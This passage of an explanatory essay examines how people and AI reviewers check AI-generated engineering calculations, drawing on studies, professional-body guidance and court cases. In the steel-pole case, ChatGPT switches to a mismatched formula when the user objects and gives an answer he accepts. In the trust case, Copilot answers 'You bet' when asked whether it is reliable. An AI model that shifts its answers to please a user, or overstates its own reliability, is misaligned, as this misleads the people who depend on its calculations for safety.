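Students who used AI tools more often tended to judge less accurately (a correlation of −0.36), but the evidence is weak because only 38 students took part and each answered four questions. The students also knew they were looking for mistakes, whereas someone copying a number into a report may not be looking for any. The questions tested basic concepts and did not involve following a long calculation.

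*Evaluating Student Concept Mastery through Critical Analysis of AI-Generated Engineering Mechanics Solutions* (Rape, 2026) reports on two strength of materials exams in which 24 students solved some problems themselves and critiqued Claude Sonnet 4.5's full worked solutions to others. On seven of the eight topics, the average mark was higher for critiquing a solution than for producing one. The exception was a problem that Claude got fundamentally wrong, where students averaged 18 out of 25 for the critique and 21.25 for solving it themselves. Only about 12 students did each version, and the critique marks covered explaining and correcting the errors as well as finding them.

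There seems to be no comparable study of practising engineers, so the nearest evidence comes from other professions. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments of whether tumour cells made up more than 25 percent of a sample, and could change their answers after seeing an AI's estimate. They switched to the AI's answer 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and replacing a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38. Those 38 are 7 percent of all the assessments, including the ones where the AI was right, so the rate must have been higher among those where the AI was wrong.

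Engineers may do better than students when they review a familiar kind of calculation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports much weaker signs of over-reliance on AI, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. In an experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work. The same may happen when engineers review AI-written code, because reading a program takes much more work than reading a number.

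### What spreadsheet inspectors find

Researchers have studied spreadsheet errors for decades, and a script written for one job has much in common with a spreadsheet. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, counts nine experiments in which more than 1,000 people inspected spreadsheets and found, on average, 60 percent of the errors.

How many reviewers find an error depends heavily on its type. In one experiment, 65 people with an average of nearly seven years' experience looked for errors a researcher had planted, and none found them all. More than half noticed a missing variable, 38 percent noticed a formula that added where it should have multiplied, and 15 percent noticed a number stored as text, which a spreadsheet leaves out of its totals.

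*The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) used errors that people had made naturally. Students had built 44 spreadsheets containing 97 errors, and other students each inspected one spreadsheet. The inspectors found 69 percent of the slips, where the builder had the right formula in mind but entered it wrongly. They found only 48 percent of the errors in which the builder had the wrong plan before typing anything, and these made up 84 percent of all the errors.

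The strongest language models rarely make arithmetic mistakes, and many of their remaining errors are wrong formulas or assumptions. These are hard for a reviewer to find because a wrong formula that is typed correctly doesn't look odd. The reviewer has to know what should be there.

*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) describes experiments in which accountants found only slightly more errors than business students, and experienced spreadsheet users found no more than beginners. Teamwork made a bigger difference than experience. Students working alone found 63 percent of the errors, while teams of three found 83 percent.

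Careful inspection is also slow. According to Aurigemma and Panko, inspectors miss many more errors when they read faster than 100 to 200 lines of code an hour. An agent can write a 2,000-line program in minutes, but each reviewer would need 10 to 20 hours to inspect it at that rate.

Many people just look over the results to see whether they seem reasonable. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, calls this a "whiskey cure", after a popular but useless remedy for the common cold. He recommends doing it, but not relying on it alone. The rough estimate for the radiator was a stronger check because the reviewer could compare the answer with a figure instead of relying on a feeling.

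### The steel poles that bent

In 2023, that feeling led Stephen Kiers to reject the more accurate answers and keep a bad one. In *A Forensic Analysis of LLM Math Errors*, he describes building an obstacle course for his son's birthday party, with a rope attached to the top of 7-foot steel poles. He asked ChatGPT how much sideways pull a pole could take. He put the course up in May, and the poles bent almost immediately.

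The answer depends on the pipe's moment of inertia, I, which measures how well the shape of its cross-section resists bending. For a pipe with an outer diameter of 1.9 inches and an inner diameter of 1.61 inches,

I = π/64 × (1.9⁴ − 1.61⁴) = 0.31 in⁴.

In different conversations, ChatGPT gave values of 0.00378, 0.0183, 0.091 and 0.543 in⁴. All four are wrong, and the largest is about 140 times the smallest.

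A pole starts to bend permanently when the stress at its base reaches the steel's yield strength. For a common steel that yields at 36,000 pounds per square inch, a sideways force at the top does this at

F = σI/(cL) = 36,000 × 0.31/(0.95 × 84) ≈ 140 pounds,

where σ is the yield strength, c the pipe's outer radius and L its height in inches. Kiers gives a range of 140 to 194 pounds, depending on the steel. The real limit was probably lower, because the ground let the base move a little and people were swinging on the rope.

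ChatGPT's answers included 43 and 99 pounds, which Kiers dismissed as hallucinations because they seemed absurdly low for steel. Both are too low for an ideal pole, but he now considers them plausible for his backyard. When he objected to the 43 pounds, ChatGPT switched to Euler's formula and answered 3,203 pounds, which he accepted. Euler's formula gives the downward load at which a slender column buckles. But the rope pulled sideways, and 3,203 pounds is about 16 to 23 times too high for a sideways pull. A reviewer who only recalculated the formula would have confirmed the number, because it is nearly right for a downward load.

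Kiers did reject one answer that was far too high. ChatGPT had calculated that a somewhat thicker pipe could take 51,857 pounds, partly because it used the pipe's wall thickness instead of its outer radius for c.

A current model would probably calculate this pole's strength correctly. But Kiers could have made the same error of judgment with any model, because he kept objecting until a number matched what he expected, and he had no calculation to support that expectation. He had also asked what load would break the pole, when he needed the much lower load that would bend it permanently. He thinks he should have consulted an engineer because the answers ranged from about 40 to more than 50,000 pounds.

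### AI reviewers in 2025

Language models performed poorly in early tests as reviewers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes SPOT, a benchmark of 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The papers' own authors had acknowledged every error. Each model read a whole paper, including the figures, and listed the mistakes it saw.

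The best of the ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 percent of the errors. Only 6.1 percent of the problems it reported matched a known error, so a person would have had to check about 16 of them to find one. In eight runs on the same paper, the models rarely found the same errors again.

In one materials paper, o3 wrongly reported a contradiction between the best acid concentration, given as 0.006 to 0.016 moles per litre, and the 0.2 moles per litre that the experimenters used. The lower figures were for the final mixture and the higher one was for the acid before mixing. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly noticed that a surface area in the same paper was given in square centimetres instead of square metres, an error of a factor of 10,000. Its report counted as a false alarm because the error wasn't on SPOT's list.

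By the end of the year, a different test had given much better results. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published AI papers. GPT-5 listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or totals, then rechecked the list to remove false alarms. The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. The researchers examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263 (83.2 percent).

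To see what the checker missed, they inserted 90 mistakes into copies of five of their own papers, and it found 60.0 percent. The checker proposed a correct fix for 75.8 percent of the mistakes it identified. For the rest it offered a wrong fix or none, so an author can't safely accept every suggestion unread. Most of the mistakes in the published papers were minor, unlike those in SPOT, so the rise from 21 to 60 percent isn't a reliable measure of progress.

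### AI reviewers in 2026

In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on SPOT, using only the 29 errors in equations and proofs from its mathematics and computer science papers. The model found 55.2 percent of them in one reading. Google's tool, which uses the same model but divides a paper into parts and spends more computing time on the difficult ones, found 89.7 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with o3's, because Jayaram and colleagues also graded more leniently.

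This test measured only detection, and a separate survey suggests that false alarms were still common. Researchers tried an earlier version of the tool on their own papers before submitting them to two conferences. More than 90 percent found it helpful, but only 56 percent at one conference and 65 percent at the other described its feedback as mostly or entirely factual.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured how well human and AI reviewers find errors in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors involved equations, numbers, citations and general matters such as a contradiction between the abstract and the text. Each model reviewed the papers when given a one-sentence request for a referee's report, and again when given 978 lines of instructions on what to check. The table shows the share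 of errors found.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, long instructions | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 as an agent with tools | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

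Readers therefore learn little from the statement "An AI reviewed it" unless they also know which model was used and what instructions it received. The Claude agent could run code in both conditions, but with the short request it wrote no scripts for the astrophysics papers and found 42.2 percent of their numerical errors. With the long instructions, it wrote 21 longer scripts and found 91.1 percent. A user who wants a model to recalculate the numbers should ask for that explicitly.

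For most reviewers, fewer than 10 percent of complaints were clearly false, but complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. For the stronger systems combined, 30 percent of complaints about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning.

An example from Rape's course shows how a model's criticism of an equation can be wrong. Rape gave Claude a problem about a rigid beam held by a pin and two round rods, and asked it to write a solution with several deliberate errors and list them. Claude listed a balance of moments as having the wrong signs, but its "correct" version is the same equation multiplied by −1. It also wrote that using d² instead of πd²/4 for a rod's area makes the stress too large by a factor of 1.27, but the stress is too small by that factor. It did not list a real error, a balance of vertical forces that omits the force from the pin.

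More elaborate review systems help more with some kinds of error than others. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tested one that keeps a running summary as it reads. It found 10 to 18 percentage points more of the planted errors in claims, reasoning and experiments than a single reading did. For small changes to formulas, it found 47 percent, compared with 46 percent for a single reading.

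Tests that use planted errors probably overstate how well AI reviewers would find the errors in a vibe-coded analysis. If a researcher swaps two digits in a finished paper, the new number contradicts a table or sentence elsewhere, and a careful reader can find the conflict without knowing the subject. A radiator calculation that leaves out sunlight contains no such conflict, so the reviewer has to know that the radiator will face the Sun to notice the omission.

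Software that checks equations while a model is writing, such as the program by Elimelech and colleagues, misses many errors too. Depending on the model, the program detected a false equation in 22 to 72 percent of the wrong answers. In those cases, the model reached the right result 21 to 51 percent of the time after the program intervened. Elimelech and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which models that reconsidered their work without outside feedback did no better or did worse.

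### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

An equation checker can catch a language model's error because it calculates the values separately. A second model may make the same error as the first. In the problem about gravity on a rotating Earth, different models gave the same wrong number. Asking the same model again can help even less. Deutsch and Oca put 20 basic mechanics questions to GPT-5.1 100 times each, and on two of them it chose the same wrong answer every time.

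The effect on a review is easy to calculate. Suppose two models each get a fraction p of problems wrong, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models always fail on the same problems. The fraction that both get wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each model is wrong on 10 percent of problems (p = 10 percent) and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 percent of problems. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5 percent. In the worst case, the models give the same wrong number whenever both are wrong. They then agree on 91 percent of problems, and 6 percent of those answers are wrong. Accepting only the answers they agree on therefore cuts the error rate from 10 percent to 6 percent. With independent errors, it would fall to about 1 percent.

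Human reviewers have the same problem. If each of Panko's students had an independent 63 percent chance of finding any given error, teams of three should have found 95 percent of the errors (1 − 0.37³), but they found 83 percent. One likely reason is that some errors are hard for everyone, so similar reviewers tend to miss the same ones. For example, if each student had a 95 percent chance of finding each error in the easy half and a 31 percent chance in the hard half, one student would still find 63 percent on average, but a team of three would find 84 percent.

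Agreement between models is still some evidence, and it has sometimes been better evidence than a human reference. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), nearly all the models disagreed with certain entries in a reference dataset, and those entries turned out to be wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts audited answers that physics benchmarks had marked wrong and found the benchmark at fault in 63 percent of cases. A disagreement between a model and an engineer is therefore a reason to recheck both calculations.

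### Making a review more independent

The best protection against an error is to check the result with a different method, which is less likely to fail in the same way. Anyone who reworked Euler's formula for Kiers's pole would have got about 3,200 pounds again. Calculating the stress at the base gives 140 pounds, and pulling on a spare pole with a scale would have given an answer without any formula. For arithmetic, running code is a different method from reading. With the same long instructions, Claude found 79.1 percent of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers by reading alone and 91.1 percent when it could also run scripts.

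It also helps if the reviewer works out an answer before seeing the first one. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on an AI's bad advice if they have to make their own decision before seeing it. An engineer can write down an estimate before opening the report, and a user can give a second model only the original problem, in a new conversation. The reviewer still needs to read the first calculation afterwards to locate any errors.

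A model from a different developer may have different weaknesses, but the benefit of using one is hard to measure. In Schwartz's project, GPT solved the integral that Claude had got wrong. Zubeldia and colleagues built a reviewer called Skepthical from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, along with code, computer algebra and a step that reads the cited papers. It found 70.6 percent of the errors in the astrophysics papers, compared with 61.3 percent for GPT-5.5 alone with the long instructions and 68.9 percent with a shorter version. On the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 with the long instructions did slightly better than Skepthical. Zubeldia and colleagues did not test a version of Skepthical with only one developer's models, so their results don't show how much the mixture contributed.

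## Who answers for the result, and what must be published with it?

Even careful reviewers, human or AI, miss some errors, so someone has to be responsible for those that remain. When a calculation is made with a language model, professional bodies hold the person who used the model responsible. That person can answer for a number only if they know how it was calculated, and readers need much the same information to check it.

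### The case of Engineer A

The ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) publishes opinions on individual cases. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-2), an environmental engineer, "Engineer A", has to write a report on a groundwater contaminant for a client and prepare plans for changing the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts has retired. Engineer A uses AI for both jobs, including a drafting tool they have never used before, and doesn't tell the client.

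Engineer A checks the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching the web for copied phrases. Engineer A gives the plans only a cursory look and makes a few adjustments to suit the site. The client is satisfied with the report, though it reads as if two people had written it. The client finds misaligned dimensions in the plans, which also lack safety features required by local regulations.

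The board found the use of AI for the report partly ethical. Engineer A was competent in the subject and had checked the text. But Engineer A had left out the technical citations and had entered the client's information into an open AI tool without permission, which the board considered equivalent to making it public.

The board was more critical of the plans. It found that Engineer A had failed to keep "responsible charge" of the work before sealing it, though it did not object to the drafting tool itself. An engineer in responsible charge takes part from conception to completion, and personally makes the engineering decisions or directs the people who make them. Under NSPE's definition, reviewing the documents afterwards is not enough if the engineer had no part in the design. The board compared an AI tool to an intern, for whom the engineer should set guidelines and constraints, and whose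 work the engineer should challenge and understand before accepting it.

This rule is demanding for calculations. If someone asks a model how far a beam will sag and then rechecks the arithmetic, the formula still came from the model, and perhaps so did the assumptions about how the beam is supported. To be in responsible charge, the engineer would have to make those choices or deliberately approve each one.

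The board seems to have applied a looser rule to the report, accepting a thorough check of a finished draft. This may be because a reader can check the facts in a report one at a time, while a safety feature missing from the plans leaves nothing on the page to check. Calculations are more like the plans, because their worst errors are often omissions.

The opinion is inconsistent about disclosure. The board writes in its discussion that Engineer A should have disclosed the use of AI, under the rule about giving credit for engineering work, because AI had shaped both documents so much. But in its conclusion, it finds no professional or ethical obligation to tell the client unless the contract requires it, and only advises engineers to consider doing so when AI plays a significant role. Disclosure alone would not have supplied the missing safety features, although it might have prompted the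 client to look for them sooner.

The board has ruled on new tools before. In Case 90-6, it allowed engineers to seal documents made with computer-aided drafting systems, provided the work was done under their direction and control. Case 98-3 concerned a CD-ROM advertised as letting even someone who had never designed a highway do so by pointing and clicking. The board decided that an engineer with no experience in such work could not ethically rely on the CD-ROM to offer design services.

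### What structural engineers are told

In its 2025 guidance, the Institution of Structural Engineers similarly holds the person who used a language model responsible for the quality of the work. It tells engineers to treat the model as an inexperienced junior who is overconfident and unlikely to ask for help, and it tells checkers to review the model's calculations as they would a graduate's.

Part of the guidance's reasoning is out of date. It describes language models as "not capable of reliably performing calculations", which was a fair description of many models at the time. Yang and Wang's tests showed that the best models now make few mistakes on standard mechanics problems. But the advice to check the work still applies, because a model cannot take responsibility for the result.

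IStructE also strongly discourages using language models as independent checkers. Designers may use the models to look for omissions in their own work, but once a designer issues a calculation for review, a competent chartered or licensed engineer must check it and accept responsibility for it.

The rules are stricter for the more demanding checks on British roads and bridges, known as Category 2 and Category 3. To guard against shared mistakes, designers must record which language model they used, and checkers must not use the same one or any tool based on it. This can be hard to arrange because many in-house tools are commercial models under another name, so a firm has to find out what its own software runs on. Checkers also can't avoid the designer's model unless they know which one it was, which is a practical reason to name the model in every calculation record.

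The institution's *Artificial intelligence implementation checklist* is about management. It asks firms to write an AI policy, appoint someone to lead on AI, let staff report concerns anonymously, keep an inventory of software and retire tools when the design codes change. It also says that junior engineers should be trained before they get access to AI tools, so that they don't lose basic skills, and that senior engineers should review AI-generated designs. No item covers how to check a calculation, so a firm could complete the whole checklist and still issue a number that nobody had traced to a formula.

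### Experts in court

Courts have begun to ask what an expert must be able to explain about a figure from a chatbot. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), Schopf, a New York State judge, ruled on a dispute over a family trust. The beneficiary argued that the trustee should have sold the trust's house in the Bahamas years earlier and invested the money. His expert estimated how much $250,000 would have grown in a Vanguard index fund, and used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to cross-check his calculations. At the hearing, the expert could not recall what he had asked Copilot or say which sources it had used.

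The court tried Copilot on three of its own computers. Asked what $250,000 in that fund would have been worth after 16 years, Copilot answered $949,070.97 on the first, $948,209.63 on the second and a little over $951,000 on the third. The court also asked Copilot whether it was reliable, and the answer began "You bet". Schopf wrote that the differences between the three figures were not large, but that their existence cast doubt on Copilot as a source of evidence.

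The three answers differ by about 0.3 percent, which wouldn't matter in most engineering calculations. The expert's other mistakes were more serious. He started the calculation at the end of 2004, more than three years before the trust owned the house. At a growth rate of 8 percent a year, three extra years would add 26 percent to the result. His calculation of the damages also ignored the $485,000 that the trust received when it sold the house in 2022. Both mistakes would have remained even if Copilot had returned the same figure on all three computers, so consistent answers to a repeated prompt don't show that the result is correct.

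Schopf rejected the expert's calculations mainly because of these other faults. The damages figure did not affect the outcome, since he found that the trustee had not breached her duty. He also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they introduce it, and that the court should first hold a hearing on whether the method is generally accepted in its field. New York's highest court had earlier allowed evidence from software that analyses DNA. In that case, experts had explained the mathematics at such a hearing, and peer-reviewed articles had covered the method.

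The law professor Eric Goldman thinks no special rule for AI was necessary. In *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, he argues that an expert who uses a spreadsheet probably has to disclose it so that the other side can check the assumptions and numbers, and that the same duty to show one's work covers questions put to a chatbot. This standard suits engineering well because it requires experts to disclose the calculation, whatever tool produced it.

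A federal court in New York was more lenient with an expert on tool design. According to Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Experts Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design*, he had finished his report on how to attach an axe head to its handle before he asked ChatGPT, which gave a similar answer. The court saw "little risk" that this had affected his judgment, because he had based his opinion on decades of experience in manufacturing and engineering. The expert in the trust case had also used a chatbot as a cross-check, but the axe expert's opinion did not depend on it.

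### The explosion at Watson Grinding

The most prominent case so far concerns a January 2020 explosion that killed three people at Watson Grinding, a factory in Houston. A hose had leaked flammable gas. The people suing the manufacturer 3M alleged that it had failed to service the factory's gas detection system properly, and 3M hired an expert from an engineering firm to defend its conduct.

3M's expert witness had asked ChatGPT for a report that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault", according to Koebler (2026), in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*. Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026) reports that this came out after an opposing lawyer noticed a five-page document that looked AI-generated. The expert's deposition stopped for three hours while he collected his ChatGPT logs, which came to 350 pages. In one exchange, he had uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment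 and asked, "what am I looking at?" 3M, which had paid $90,000 for the report, tried to disqualify its own expert, but the plaintiffs called him to the stand.

The plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had written more than 80 percent of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (September 2026). The trial had ended on 10 August, when the jury found 3M partly responsible. Plagiarism Today puts 3M's share of the blame at 30 percent and the award at $61.5 million, while *Jury Finds 3M Partially Responsible for Fatal 2020 Explosion, Awards $62.3M* (Casady, 2026) puts the award at $62.3 million. Nobody can say how much the ChatGPT logs influenced the jury. The company had also been found partly responsible in two similar cases and plans to appeal all three decisions.

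The complaints in this coverage were that the expert had told the model what to conclude and had let it do most of the writing. None of the coverage mentions a disputed engineering calculation, but an engineer can also tell a model what to conclude by asking it to show that a bracket is strong enough. The model may then choose assumptions that make the bracket pass. A neutral request would ask for the load at which the bracket fails.

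These cases have been about an investment, the design of an axe and the authorship of a report, so we can still only guess how a court would treat a vibe-coded structural calculation. However, *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025) lists faulty calculations among the errors that AI can introduce into an expert's report. It describes penalties ranging from a mild admonishment to the exclusion of the expert's opinions, which can decide a case.

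### What a published analysis should contain

A reader who wants to check a published number needs most of what a conventional calculation record contains, along with some details about the language model. The table shows an example record for the 24-foot steel beam from the earlier Python example. The sources, versions and names are invented.

| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Code | The complete program and the command that reproduces the sag of 5.15 inches |
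| Inputs and sources | Span of 24 feet, from the floor plan, revision B; load of 2,000 pounds per foot, from the load schedule; section properties, from the steelmaker's tables |
| Software | Python 3.13, Pint 0.25 |
| Tests and results | A 10-foot beam with the same section and 1,000 pounds per foot should sag 0.078 inches; the program returned 0.078 |
| Known omissions | Sag caused by shear; vibration; whether the steel stays elastic |
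| Use of AI | GPT-6 Astra chose the formula and wrote the program; J. Smith supplied the inputs and the type of support |
| Checking | A. Jones read the code, compared the supports with the drawing and calculated the sag separately by hand |

The list of omissions may be the most useful part of this record. The program correctly calculates a sag of 5.15 inches and passes its test, but neither result shows that the beam is unsuitable. A reader who sees from the list that nobody has checked whether the steel stays elastic can calculate the bending stress and find that it is too high for common structural steel.

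It is worth asking a colleague or a second model what else is missing, because listing an effect takes far less work than adding it to the program.

The record should give some detail about tests and checking. "All tests passed" means little if the tests were based on the same misunderstanding as the program, as happened with some of the finite element agents. "Reviewed by an engineer" could describe anything from a glance at the answer to a day spent reading the code. If an agent tried several load cases, mesh sizes or methods, the record should list them all, including any that gave unwelcome answers.

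Each input needs a stated source, even when its value looks obvious. A model may supply a typical value for a missing input, and in the finished program this value looks like one the user took from a drawing. Labelling each input as measured, looked up or assumed takes a few words and helps a reviewer see where to start.

### Why the prompt and transcript are not enough

Some people publish their prompt, or the whole conversation, instead of the code. A prompt doesn't determine the calculation, because the same prompt can produce different answers, as it did with Copilot in the trust case. The provider may also change or withdraw the model.

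A transcript is better because it preserves the answer the model gave. If it includes the complete program and all the inputs, a reader can copy them and rerun the calculation. But a transcript often contains only the model's description of what the program did, which may be wrong. The transcript may also be too long to read. In the Houston case, the ChatGPT logs are 350 pages long and the report is 30.

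Yet a transcript can show how the user framed the question, which the code can't. The program for a bracket looks the same whether the engineer asked how strong the bracket is or asked the model to show that it is strong enough. A transcript also shows whether the user kept objecting until the answer suited them, as Stephen Kiers did with his steel poles. For an important analysis, it makes sense to keep both the transcript and the code, and to publish the code with a short account of the conversation. Koebler notes that the other side in a lawsuit can obtain the prompts anyway.

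### Will the code run on another machine?

Published code is useful only if other people can run it, and some AI-written programs fail the first time. About 15 percent of Uddin's building-site scripts crashed. That figure is only a rough guide for other analyses, because current models write better code than the small ones he tested, but his scripts were short and longer programs have more ways to fail.

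A program that works on its author's machine can fail elsewhere because something is missing. The beam program stops at its first line if the reader hasn't installed Pint. Other programs read a data file from a folder that exists only on the author's laptop, or need a licence for commercial software. These failures are obvious, and a list of requirements prevents most of them.

Differences between software versions can be harder to notice. SciPy, a widely used Python library for scientific computing, has a function called `simpson` that estimates the area under a curve from a set of points. The standard rule handles intervals in pairs, so the function needs a special method when the number of intervals is odd. SciPy changed that method in version 1.11. For the curve y = x³, with points at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the default setting used to return 21.0 and now returns 20.5. The exact area is 20.25.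 Both versions run without a warning, so a reader whose result differs from the published one might suspect a mistake in the analysis when only the library version is different.

The author can guard against this by recording the version of every library and publishing the expected output. A simple test is to copy the files to a clean machine, follow the written instructions and see whether the published number comes out. It's best if someone else does this, because the author will fill in missing steps from memory without noticing. Getting the same number shows that the record is complete, though the number can still be wrong.

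### Four chatbot reviews of one model

The engineer Andrew McCalip built a public model that compares the cost of computing in orbiting data centres with the cost of computing on the ground using electricity from gas turbines. He published the code and a list of what the model leaves out, invited corrections, and linked to reviews by four chatbots.

One of the four appears to be *Techno-Economic Model Fact-Check*, written by Claude. It confirms most of the physical constants and reports three "critical" errors. The first is that McCalip gives the International Space Station's solar arrays 3 watts per kilogram, when the correct figure is 28. The second is that his solar cells are 22 percent efficient, when modern space cells reach 28 to 32 percent. The third is that he assigns a gas turbine's output of 430 megawatts to the wrong configuration. A January 2026 copy of McCalip's model still used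 3 watts per kilogram and 22 percent.

That doesn't necessarily mean McCalip ignored valid corrections. According to the review, the space station figure is a baseline for comparison, so correcting it may not change the cost. The review's 28 watts also counts only the mass of the array, and would be lower if it included batteries and supporting structure. The review accepts that 22 percent is appropriate for older silicon cells, so McCalip may have deliberately chosen a cheaper cell. An author who links to a review can help readers by stating which criticisms they accept and why they reject the others.

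The review also makes a clear mistake of its own. McCalip sets the temperature of deep space at 3 kelvin, and the measured value is 2.725. Because radiation depends on the fourth power of temperature, the review concludes that the model overestimates the heat a radiator can lose to space by about 46 percent. But that is roughly the error in the radiation arriving from deep space, which is about 47 percent greater at 3 kelvin. The difference is less than two millionths of a watt per square metre, while the 60 °C panel in the earlier radiator example gives off 629 watts per square metre. The model also slightly underestimates the heat lost, because warmer surroundings make it harder to lose heat.

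Meanwhile, the review puts what may be the most important thermal problem last on its list. The model needs to know how much of the Earth's infrared radiation reaches the panel, which depends on a number called the view factor. McCalip's formula is

VF = 0.08 + (90 − β) × 0.002,

where β is the angle in degrees between the Sun and the plane of the orbit. At β = 90°, a satellite flies along the line between day and night, and a panel that faces the Sun is edge-on to the Earth. The formula gives 0.08, but at an altitude of 550 km, the standard geometry gives about 0.26 for each face of the panel. If McCalip's number is meant to apply to each face, the model leaves out

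0.9 × 237 × (0.26 − 0.08) ≈ 38 watts per square metre,

where 0.9 is the emissivity and 237 the Earth's infrared radiation in watts per square metre. This is about 6 percent of what the panel gives off at 60 °C. The review noticed that the formula looked odd, but it compared it with the value for a panel facing straight down, 0.85, and classed the problem as minor.

Readers can find all this only because the formula is public. If only the headline cost had been published, nobody could have checked the view factor. The review was useful despite its mistakes because it pointed to a formula worth checking. But a reader who only counted the critical errors it listed, or a developer who corrected them in the order given, would have had a poor idea of what mattered. Claude's page states at both the top and the bottom that its content is unverified.

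### What a warning label achieves

The other model, the *AI Mega-Constellation Explorer*, is an interactive website about large fleets of computing satellites. It estimates the size of their radiators and solar panels and how often the satellites would collide. Claude Fable 5 generated it under the supervision of A. Golkar. A warning at the top says that verification is still under way and adds, "Do not trust the model results unless manually verified."

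The warning is honest and makes clear who did what. A reader could hardly claim later that the site had misled them about its status. But it applies equally to every number on the site, so it doesn't help anyone decide which results are sound. It also leaves the checking to the reader, who may not have the time or the knowledge, and it is lost when someone copies a number into a report. The warnings that NASA's standard requires are more informative because they are specific to each result.

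The site comes closer to this further down, where it lists its assumptions and their limits. One listed assumption is that each satellite is a collision target four times the area of its radiator. The true target could be between one and four times that area, and the collision rate is proportional to the target's area, so a reader knows that this assumption alone could make the rate up to four times too high.

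A more worrying entry concerns the collision calculation, which assumes that the orbits are randomly spread around the Earth. According to the entry, this is wrong if all the satellites fly along the line between day and night, a case that the site does not model. Yet elsewhere the site describes this orbit as attractive, because the satellites need no battery and can use a smaller solar array. Someone who read only the general warning would not learn that the collision estimates may be least reliable for a design that engineers would especially like to use.

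The site's "Validation" section compares its radiator and power supply results with a separate model by S. G. Turyshev. The site acknowledges that Turyshev did not model collisions between satellites of the same fleet, so the comparison does not support the site's main results, which concern those collisions. Agreement with another model is also not validation in the engineering sense.

A reader can check some of the site's claims by hand, such as the claim that letting the chips run at 105 °C instead of 70 °C cuts the size of the radiator roughly in half. If the radiator were as hot as the chips and faced deep space, the fourth-power law would reduce the area by only about a third. The reduction would reach a half if, for example, the radiator were 30 °C cooler than the chips and its surroundings were equivalent to a surface at −13 °C. Both values are plausible for a satellite near the Earth.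 The claim may well be right, but it depends on those two values, so anyone quoting it would have to quote them as well.

### Is this too much work for a small analysis?

Most calculations are small, and writing a full record for each could take longer than the calculation. If every blog post needed a test report and a named checker, people would stop publishing estimates or fill in the forms without doing the checks. Some inputs are also confidential. NSPE's board criticised Engineer A for putting a client's information into an AI tool without permission, and publishing the same information would have been worse.

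The amount of work can depend on what is at stake. The Hanford contractor CPCCo accepts an email as the record for a simple calculation, and IStructE applies its strictest independence rules only to the more demanding categories of check. For a rough estimate in a blog post, two or three sentences are enough to give the formula, the inputs and their sources, and to say that a model supplied them. If an engineer will use the number to choose between designs, the code, the tests and the list of omissions are worth including. If someone could be hurt, the record needs everything in the table above, and the checker should be independent. When the inputs are confidential, the engineer can give the full record to the client and the checker, and publish the code with made-up values.

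Expense is a weak excuse when a lot depends on the result. The expert in the trust case testified that a full analysis was the industry standard but he had not done one because it cost too much. It would have meant going through about 216 monthly statements. Schopf pointed out that the expert had been paid at least $35,092.50, and wrote that such an admission would normally end the court's inquiry into whether an analysis was reliable. An agent could now read those statements quickly, but somebody would still have to check its work.

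Saving the code takes almost no effort, even for an estimate that doesn't seem to matter. The author can add tests and sources later if someone wants to use the number for something more serious.
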